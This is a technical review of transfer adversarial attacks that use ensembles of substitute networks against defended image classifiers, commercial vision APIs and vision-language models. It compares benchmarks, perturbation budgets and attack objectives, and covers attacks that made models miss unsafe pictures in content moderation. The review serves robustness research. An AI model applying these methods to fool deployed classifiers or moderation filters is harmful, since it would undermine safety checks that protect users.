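The best-known denoiser in this literature is HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser), a separate network placed in front of the classifier. A denoiser trained only to restore the original colour values can leave a faint residue, which grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. HGD is therefore trained so that the cleaned picture produces nearly the same values deep inside the classifier as the original.

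Purification has the same aim but relies more on a model of what normal pictures look like. NRP trains a purifying network without class labels, using perturbations that distort the features another network extracts. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure adds enough random noise to hide the perturbation but not the object, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

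Randomised smoothing leaves the noise in. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the underlying classifier f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This defence comes with a proof. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change to the picture with an L2 length below

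$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

A transfer attack makes a much larger change than that. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 16/255 moves it a distance of about 24. The guarantee doesn't cover a change this large, so only experiments can show whether smoothing resists it.

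### From one substitute to four

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests all of these defences except ensemble adversarial training. Its attacks have a budget of 16/255, and most take ten steps with momentum. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each defended target misclassified. The attacks with one substitute used ResNet-50, which is also one of the four networks in the ensembles.

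| Attack | Substitutes | Adversarial training | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| Plain averaging | 4 | 43.4 | 31.4 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 20.6 |
| AdaEA | 4 | 43.5 | 31.3 | 66.3 | 95.5 | 20.7 |
| SVRE | 4 | 43.8 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 95.2 | 17.4 |
| SMER | 4 | 43.0 | 30.6 | 62.0 | 90.7 | 17.4 |
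| Common Weakness Attack | 4 | 43.9 | 30.7 | 42.7 | 96.0 | 16.9 |
| DRA | 1, fine-tuned | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 1 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Going from one substitute to four with the same momentum attack added 45.1 points against HGD and 35.3 against NRP. It added only 7.3 against DiffPure, 4.0 against smoothing and 2.8 against adversarial training.

The benchmark's success rate includes mistakes on unaltered pictures, and hardened classifiers make many of them. This inflates the scores against the adversarially trained target, where even I-FGSM reaches 39.7%. Wang and colleagues don't publish these error rates, so nobody can subtract them exactly.

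The weakest attacks in the benchmark roughly indicate how often each target errs without an attack. Across dozens of methods, the lowest score is 38.4% against the adversarially trained target and 26.2% against smoothing. If those scores are the clean error rates, the single-substitute attack fooled 3.6% of the pictures that the adversarially trained target would otherwise have got right, and four substitutes fooled 8.1%. For smoothing, the figures are 1.6% and 7.0%.

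If this estimate is about right, three extra substitutes more than doubled the attack's real effect on both targets, which is not apparent from the raw scores. But under attack, these targets still correctly classified more than nine in ten of the pictures they had classified correctly without it. The true clean error rates may be somewhat lower than the estimate, which would make all four figures higher. Against HGD, the weakest attack scored just 1.4%, so clean errors can explain almost none of the rise from 17.9% to 63.0%.

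Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem, because a mistake on a clean picture will rarely be the label the attacker chose. L2T, an attack that learns how to transform the picture at each step, made its examples on ResNet-50 alone. It produced the chosen label 93.6% of the time on an undefended transformer and 86.8% of the time on HGD, but only 0.2% of the time on the adversarially trained target and never on the smoothed one. Plain averaging over four substitutes almost never produced the chosen label on any of the defences, but it also failed on the undefended transformers, so its low scores are better evidence of a weak attack than of strong defences.

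HGD therefore behaves much like an undefended target. This makes sense because the classifier behind the denoiser is ordinary, so a perturbation that gets through the denoiser can exploit the same weaknesses as in an undefended model. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and four ordinary substitutes share few of its remaining weaknesses.

### The method of combination hardly matters here

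Like the results on undefended transformers, the benchmark's overall scores do not support the claim by Wang and colleagues that plain averaging is suboptimal. Plain averaging scored a mean of 66.8% across all 13 models. Of the four methods they cite as better, only AdaEA beat it, with 67.1%. SVRE scored 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and the Common Weakness Attack 59.7%.

These averages include the four substitutes, which plain averaging fooled 99.7% of the time. On the nine other models, the success rates were 52.6% for AdaEA, 52.2% for plain averaging, 51.7% for SMER, 51.4% for SVRE and 43.2% for the Common Weakness Attack. With 1,000 pictures per model, the differences among the first four methods are too small to rank them.

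SVRE, SMER and the Common Weakness Attack use the substitutes in turn, which makes them the closest methods in the benchmark to a cascade. On the two most resistant targets, they did about as well as the two methods that average across substitutes. All five ensemble attacks scored between 43.0% and 43.9% against adversarial training and between 30.6% and 31.4% against smoothing.

One ensemble method in the benchmark, the Gaussian sampling of Li, Guo and colleagues, did clearly beat plain averaging, scoring 74.1% overall. But its main innovation is in producing the substitutes rather than combining them.

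DRA ("distribution relevant attack") takes the same approach further with a single network. The attacker fine-tunes ResNet-50 until its gradients match the directions in which real pictures of a class become more or less typical. Following these gradients pushes the picture away from its class as the data define it, rather than exploiting a quirk of one network. DRA scored 86.4% overall, almost 20 points more than plain averaging over four substitutes. Against smoothing, DRA scored 85.7% and plain averaging scored 31.4%. The four ordinary substitutes did better only against NRP, where they scored 93.8% to DRA's 86.4%.

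OPS also gets more out of one substitute, ResNet-50, but does so by applying random transformations and perturbations when calculating gradients instead of by fine-tuning. It scored 91.2% overall. In targeted attacks, it produced the chosen label 45.2% of the time on the adversarially trained target but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Almost every other attack in the benchmark shows the reverse pattern, so the OPS row needs checking before anyone relies on it.

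Comparing DRA or OPS with the ensembles isn't a fair test of the methods. Wang and colleagues warn that scores from different categories of attack can mislead, since an attacker can combine the methods, and that many recent attacks gain strength by calculating far more gradients. Still, the results show that an attacker using four ordinary networks and a simple attack falls far short of what transfer can achieve at this budget.

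### A quarter of the budget

A perturbation budget of 16/255 is large for testing a defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a perturbation of this size can damage a picture's content so much that many models fail on it, even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend a budget of 4/255 and count only pictures that all the compared systems classify correctly before the attack.

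Even without a defence, the smaller budget greatly reduces how often attacks transfer. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, OPS fooled three other undefended networks 71.9% of the time on average at 16/255, but only 14.3% at 4/255. The rate for another method, MEF, fell from 49.4% to 8.6%. Both methods still fooled the substitute at least 96% of the time, so the smaller budget weakened their transfer to other networks, not their attack on the substitute.

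Requiring the attack to produce a chosen label also lowers its success rate. At a budget of 16/255, OPS produced that label 11.7% of the time on the other networks, and none of the six other attacks reached 2%. Whether an attack "breaks" a set of models can depend on the budget and on what counts as success.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the smaller budget against defended targets. They ran 13 attacks on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Like Hang and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful only if the target's answer changed.

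LGV, which uses many variants of one network and doesn't query the target, fooled the ordinary target 90.1% of the time and the hardened one 2.9% of the time. BASES is closer to the parallel constructions in this report. It attacks a weighted average of ten ordinary networks and queries the target to adjust the weights. Its success rate fell from 81.1% on the ordinary target to 2.8% on the hardened one, so the ten substitutes and feedback from the target gave it no advantage over LGV against the hardened target.

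Square, which uses no substitute models, was the best attack on the hardened target, at about 16%. It changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the target closer to a mistake. Square does not need the target to share weaknesses with another model, so it avoids the problem that stops the transfer attacks.

Taking more steps also did little to help the transfer attacks against the hardened target. In a test with a larger budget, LGV fooled the ordinary target 99.7% of the time and the hardened one 15.2% of the time. Using five times as many steps raised LGV's success rate on the hardened target only to 16.4%, and raised that of ghost networks from 11.3% to 13.4%. A cascade's extra steps may help against an ordinary target, but these results give little reason to expect them to help much against a hardened one.

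Djilani and colleagues then tested stronger defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers. The best combine adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, pretraining on large datasets and other refinements. Against Swin-L, a large transformer defended this way, LGV succeeded 1.0% of the time, BASES 1.3% and Square 8.7%. Enlarging the network without changing its training made no consistent difference to attack success.

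The second-ranked defence is itself an ensemble, which mixes a hardened classifier with an ordinary one to improve accuracy on clean pictures. The ranking uses white-box attacks. Against several transfer attacks, including ghost networks and BASES, this defence did worse than classifiers with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier causes this weakness, because it resembles the attacker's ordinary substitutes.

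### Substitutes that share the target's defence

Trained networks with strong defences are public, so an attacker can use them as substitutes. Awad and colleagues tested this with four small networks as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, for a total of eight substitutes and 16 targets. They made each adversarial example from a single substitute, using a perturbation budget of 16 and a momentum method that averages gradients over copies of the picture at different brightnesses.

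The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Targets | Unaltered pictures | Ordinary substitutes | Hardened substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 26.6 |
| Hardened | 64.3 | 48.1 | 13.2 |

Adversarial examples from ordinary substitutes reduced the hardened targets' accuracy by about a quarter, while examples from hardened substitutes reduced it by about four-fifths. The budget, method and number of substitutes were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the substitutes were trained.

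Awad and colleagues hardened these targets only mildly, training them with a perturbation budget of 2 and attacking them with a budget of 16. A white-box attack with a budget of 5 reduced the hardened DenseNet-201's accuracy from 64.9% to 9.7%, so a perturbation of 16 can be expected to defeat such a network. It is more surprising that perturbations of that size from ordinary substitutes mostly failed.

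Awad and colleagues attribute the result to which parts of a picture each kind of network relies on. In their example, a photograph of an ostrich, the hardened network responds mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responds to feather texture and patches of background. Perturbations that disturb the bird's shape should work on any network that relies on shape. This explanation is plausible, but a few pictures can't establish it.

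Djilani and colleagues found the same advantage at 4/255. Against Swin-L, ghost networks succeeded 0.5% of the time when made from an ordinary WideResNet and 8.2% when made from a hardened one. The success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6% when hardened networks replaced its ten ordinary ones. AutoAttack, which had full access to Swin-L, succeeded 26.0% of the time.

The figure for BASES probably overstates how well the method works. One of its hardened substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target, and the same researchers had trained both models in the same way. Few attackers will have a substitute this similar to a private classifier. The ghost-network result doesn't have this problem, because its substitute differed from the target in both architecture and training recipe.

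LGV gained much less from a hardened starting network than most of the other attacks did. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the extra epochs at a high learning rate, which LGV uses to produce varied substitutes, undo some of the hardening that made the starting network useful.

### When hardened substitutes backfire

The two studies disagree about ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found that hardened substitutes worked better even there, while Djilani and colleagues found that they lowered success rates by an average of 35.2 percentage points across attacks. For example, the success rate of BASES against the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 81.1% to 17.9% when its substitutes were hardened.

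The budget is a likely reason. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues made PGD examples on a hardened Swin-B with a budget of 16/255, the examples fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. At 4/255, examples from a hardened ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. A hardened substitute seems to steer the attack towards large features of the object, which take a large perturbation to disturb. With a small budget, it is more effective to exploit the fine texture that ordinary networks rely on.

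The degree of hardening also differed. Awad and colleagues trained their substitutes with a budget of 2, while Djilani and colleagues chose some of the most robust public networks. Neither study varied the budget and the hardening separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

When the target is ordinary, using a substitute from the same architecture family can matter more than using a hardened one. Awad and colleagues found that an ordinary DenseNet-121 substitute reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while the hardened version reduced it to 12.0%. But a shared architecture doesn't help an ordinary substitute against a hardened target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a hardened ResNet-50 0.4% of the time.

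Even between hardened classifiers, transfer is modest at a small budget. In the same study, PGD examples made on one of four hardened networks fooled the other three 5.8% of the time on average. OPS, the best transfer method on ordinary networks, did barely better at 5.9%.

Low figures like these partly reflect how hard the targets are to fool by any means. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the rate that the same attack achieves with full access to the target:

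$$\text{normalised transfer} = \frac{\text{success of examples from a substitute}}{\text{success of examples made on the target itself}}$$

With full access, PGD fooled the hardened vision transformer 42.0% of the time. PGD examples made on the other three networks fooled it 9.8% of the time on average, a ratio of 0.23. For the hardened ConvNeXt, the ratio was 0.12. An attacker with a hardened substitute therefore succeeds roughly an eighth to a quarter as often as one with full access, at least with this simple attack.

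To find out why hardened networks share weaknesses, the researchers mark each colour value of a picture +1 if the network's gradient there is clearly positive, −1 if it is clearly negative and 0 if it is negligible. They then take the cosine similarity of two networks' maps of these marks. For example, the maps (+1, 0, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1, 0) have a similarity of 2/3, because each network is sensitive to three values and they agree on two of them. On real pictures, the similarity was consistently positive between hardened networks, but close to zero between ordinary networks and between an ordinary network and a hardened one. This fits the transfer results, although a correlation across eight networks doesn't prove that the overlap causes the transfer.

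### Attacking through a purifier

The same principle applies to purification, where the effect is much larger. Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed eight purifiers, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure and other diffusion methods, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. They first made PGD examples on the classifier alone, with a budget of 4/255. With DiffPure, the error rate was 6.0% on these examples and 4.8% on unaltered pictures, so the attack had almost no effect.

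They then added a purifier to the substitute as well, using a light diffusion model with only three denoising steps so that calculating gradients through the whole system was practical. The purifier adds random noise, which changes the gradient from run to run, so each of the 40 attack steps averaged the gradient over five runs. The error rate on the target defended by DiffPure rose to 63.6%, and the average across all eight purifiers was 79.5%.

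For the attack to work, the substitute's purifier has to be about as strong as the target's. Examples made through a blurring filter succeeded every time against that same filter but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. A perturbation that survives a weak purifier may still depend on details that a stronger one removes.

The substitute and target used the same ResNet-50, so this is not a full black-box attack. The researchers kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifiers, and the failure of the blurring filter shows that a shared classifier isn't enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier would need the perturbation to transfer across both the purifier and the classifier. They could put the strong purifier in front of several different substitutes and average their losses, but the study tested only one substitute at a time, so how well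 this would work is unknown.

### Mixing ordinary and hardened substitutes

An attacker who has no contact with the target usually doesn't know whether it is hardened. Ordinary substitutes do best against ordinary targets at small budgets, and hardened substitutes do best against hardened ones, so an ensemble with both kinds is a natural hedge.

The way substitutes are combined could matter more in an ensemble of ordinary and hardened networks than it did in the benchmark, where all the substitutes were ordinary. The two kinds of network are sensitive to different parts of a picture, so their gradients will seldom align. Averaging losses gives more weight to the models that are already fooled, which will usually be the ordinary ones. A cascade can favour the last substitute, so it would help to end on one of the same kind as the target, whether hardened or ordinary.

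There is little evidence on this question. In the targeted ImageNet test that included one robust substitute, the result depended heavily on the attacker's goal for that model. The studies of hardened substitutes change the substitutes but never compare cascade and parallel attacks using the same set.

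## Do substitute ensembles work against commercial and vision-language systems?

Adversarial examples made with public substitute models fool commercial systems, often at high rates. In two studies from 2026, attacks using only a few public image models made commercial systems describe a scene the attacker chose in about three-quarters of attempts. The rates depend heavily on how the attacker uses the substitutes and on what the researchers count as success.

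### Commercial vision services

Commercial vision services label uploaded pictures without revealing their network, training data or defences. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four such services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun. They tried 180 combinations of substitute, training data and attack method on 200 photographs for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender. Each adversarial example came from a single substitute, and on average the attacks transferred poorly.

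Mao and colleagues found that raising κ, the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, often did not help, and that one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. Hang and colleagues found that Carlini–Wagner cascades outperformed FGSM cascades, but this advantage may therefore not hold on a commercial service. However, Mao and colleagues used the L2 version of the attack and did not test cascades.

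Attack success is hard to define on these services because they return several labels from a very large, unknown list. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but a test based only on the top label would count a change from "Sports" to "Baseball" as a successful attack.

Researchers have therefore scored attacks on Google's service in different ways. *StyLess* (2023) counts any change to the top label as a success. With one ResNet-50 as the substitute, its method raised the success rate on 1,000 pictures from 75.6% to 85.2%. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also uses one ResNet-50, but its attack is targeted and succeeds if the chosen label is among the ten that Google returns. Its method succeeded on 342 of 500 pictures,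 compared with 232 for the baseline.

BASES, the query-guided ensemble that did poorly against hardened classifiers, comes from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). With 20 substitutes and a budget of 12, it changed Google's top label for 91 of 100 pictures. It needed an average of 2.9 queries per picture, so this is not a pure transfer result.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked Google's service with 100 pictures, using a perturbation limit of 16/255. When VGG-16 was the only substitute, five basic attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average. Better settings added 11.6 percentage points, and the researchers' modifications added another 10.8. They then ran six advanced attacks with a pool of eight substitutes. Success rates ranged from 52% to 83% without the modifications and from 62% to 100% with them. Three of the six attacks reached 100%, although a perfect score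 on 100 pictures is compatible with a true rate of about 97%.

The two sets of attacks differ in method as well as in the number of substitutes, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of a larger ensemble.

### Why the substitutes are usually image encoders

A vision-language model answers in free text, so it has no fixed list of labels for a substitute to share. Most attackers instead target the image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers called features. In a typical model, another module passes these features to a language model, which writes the answer. Many models use CLIP, a public encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar features.

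If an altered picture has nearly the same features as a different picture, the language model will probably describe the wrong scene. The attacker can pursue this goal without running a language model at all. Write f_m for substitute encoder m, w_m for its weight and x_t for the picture whose content the attacker wants the target to report. The basic objective is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m \left[1 - \cos\left(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_t)\right)\right]$$

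This is a fused ensemble that compares features instead of labels.

The approach works less well when the target's encoder differs from those of the substitutes. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports rounded, preliminary success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. An attacker usually doesn't know which encoder a commercial model uses.

### Judging success when the output is text

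In the simplest test, Yang and colleagues asked two commercial vision-language models, Qwen and ChatGLM, to label each picture with one word, and counted a success when the word changed. A change from "snail" to "mollusc" would count, and so would a change that the model might have made if shown the clean picture again.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* uses a different test for targeted attacks. The system under attack captions both the altered picture and the picture the attacker wanted it to see. A language model then rates how similar the captions are from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. Under its instructions, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 are for captions with the same subject but different perspectives or missing details.

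An attack can therefore succeed without hiding the original picture completely. In one example, the original showed a motorboat and the attacker wanted the models to describe sheep in a field. Several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha name from the boat. Stricter thresholds lower the success rate, which approaches zero for many models near the top of the scale.

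Chance matches are rare, however. In a test with 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255, the study's own method, O-Attack, averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models. The two weakest attacks scored 2.1% and 0.6% on the same test, so chance matches can explain very little of O-Attack's score.

Two further tests measured accuracy and detection rates instead of caption similarity. In the first, six commercial models answered questions about pictures, and O-Attack reduced their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. The second tested content moderation. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

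### More substitutes or a better objective?

The table shows average success on six of the ten commercial models. FOA-Attack and O-Attack with three substitutes use the same three CLIP encoders.

| Attack | Substitutes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4% |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2% |

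With the three encoders held fixed, changing the method from FOA-Attack to O-Attack added 35.2 points, more than the 21.4 gained by going from one substitute to three within O-Attack. (One table in the study credits MPCAttack with six substitutes, but its list of models names five.)

The fourth substitute added only 0.8 points. It has the same architecture as one of the first three and differs in its training data, so it may have brought little variety. The rates with four substitutes are all whole percentages, which suggests a smaller sample than the 1,000 pairs in the main test.

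FOA-Attack takes its features from an encoder's last layer. O-Attack uses several late layers and also compares the picture with captions of the original and desired scenes. It rewards a high average similarity to the desired scene and penalises variation between encoders and between randomly cropped views:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat{\mu} + \lambda\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

where μ̂ is the mean of the similarity scores, σ̂² is their variance and λ sets the penalty. Suppose one altered picture scores 0.6 on each of three encoders and another scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Both average 0.6, but the variances are 0 and about 0.13, so the attacker prefers the first picture. In the theory of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, variation between models' outputs raises the loss that the attacker wants to maximise.

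O-Attack also applies fresh dropout to the encoders at every step, much as Li and colleagues do with ghost networks. Even its single-substitute version therefore uses many variants of one network, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a better objective from that of more substitutes. Without the changing dropout, success with three encoders fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. That is still 25 points above FOA-Attack, so the added variety accounts for only part of the gain.

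*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the method. It gave almost every attack the same five substitutes, 1,000 image pairs and perturbation budget of 16/255. Average success on six commercial models was 34.8% for M-Attack, 39.7% for FOA-Attack, 53.7% for M-Attack-V2, 58.9% for MPCAttack and 75.0% for the paper's own attack. Even with five substitutes, the weakest attack reached only 0.1%.

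Their attack extends FOA-Attack. It matches groups of image patches as well as whole images, and it varies brightness and colour during the attack. It also gives more weight to encoders whose similarity scores have just risen, but the adjustment is small. If the score on one of two encoders rises by 10% while the other stays the same, their weights become 1.05 and 0.95.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* shows a larger benefit from the second substitute. Its attack on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which of two vision-language models was the substitute, and 41% of the time with both. A third substitute raised the success rate to 43% and a fourth to 45%. These figures are also rounded, but they fit the pattern of diminishing returns.

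### Cascade and parallel attacks on deployed systems

None of these studies compares a cascade with a parallel ensemble of the same substitutes on a deployed system. Yang and colleagues come closest. They compared their Selective Ensemble Attack, which draws a new set of four from 20 classifiers at each step, with a fixed set of four at the same budget of 16. Redrawing raised the success rate from 40% to 52% on Qwen and from 39% to 50% on ChatGLM, and it also did better on the Google and Baidu vision services.

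Each of those rates comes from 100 pictures. If the two attacks were independent samples, a 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so neither result is decisive alone. The agreement across four systems makes a real benefit more likely. However, both versions average their four models at every step, so the test measures the effect of changing the models, not of replacing a parallel attack with a cascade.

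The results on Google's service do not show which construction works better either. Of the six advanced attacks Zhang and colleagues tested, the most successful without their modifications was a version of the Common Weakness Attack, which uses the substitutes in turn within each step. It succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the next best, but the attacks differ in much besides the order in which they use the models. The modifications combine techniques for parallel and sequential ensembles. The researchers directly compared the two constructions only on models they ran themselves.

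### Hidden defences and changing models

When an attack on a commercial system fails, an outsider can't tell whether the model resisted it or the service compressed, resized or filtered the picture first. To estimate the effect of such processing, Jia and colleagues applied six known defences to the pictures, using 100 pairs per model. Average success fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. JPEG compression reduced it only to 80.3%, while a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. A company could also harden the encoder itself. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked against a Common Weakness ensemble attack in a test with 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255.

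In the tests reported in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of attempts when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at high effort, so more reasoning did not protect the model.

Newer models are not consistently more resistant to attack. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five recent models, and it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. It succeeded less often on the three GPT-5.6 models (55.7% to 61.4%) than on GPT-5.5 (69.6%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

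Results for the same attack on the same named model can differ widely between studies. In each cell below, the first figure comes from *One Attack to Fool Them All* and the second from Jia and colleagues. Both studies used a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 image pairs.

| Attack | Substitutes | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 / 5 | 29.1 / 21.9 | 42.8 / 42.5 | 38.2 / 31.2 |
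| FOA-Attack | 3 / 5 | 35.0 / 29.6 | 50.2 / 47.4 | 48.3 / 34.2 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 / 5 | 46.5 / 38.3 | 76.4 / 63.0 | 66.7 / 50.6 |
| MPCAttack | 5 / 5 | 43.5 / 39.0 | 76.7 / 62.1 | 77.6 / 67.5 |

Every rate is lower in the second study, even where the attack had more substitutes. For MPCAttack, which used the same five substitutes in both studies, the gap on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 14.6 points, far more than sampling error would produce with 1,000 pairs. The scoring rule can't explain the gap, because Jia and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, which should make their rates slightly higher. The studies used different random target pictures, and the services may have changed between the tests, but the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

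Model names are an unreliable record of what researchers tested. *One Attack to Fool Them All* includes Grok 4.3 in its main results but lists Grok 4.1 Fast among its exact model identifiers. The study warns that updates to a service can change the outputs, and recommends keeping the picture pairs, random seeds, model versions, settings and raw responses. With the raw responses, other researchers can at least rescore an old test after the company has replaced the model.
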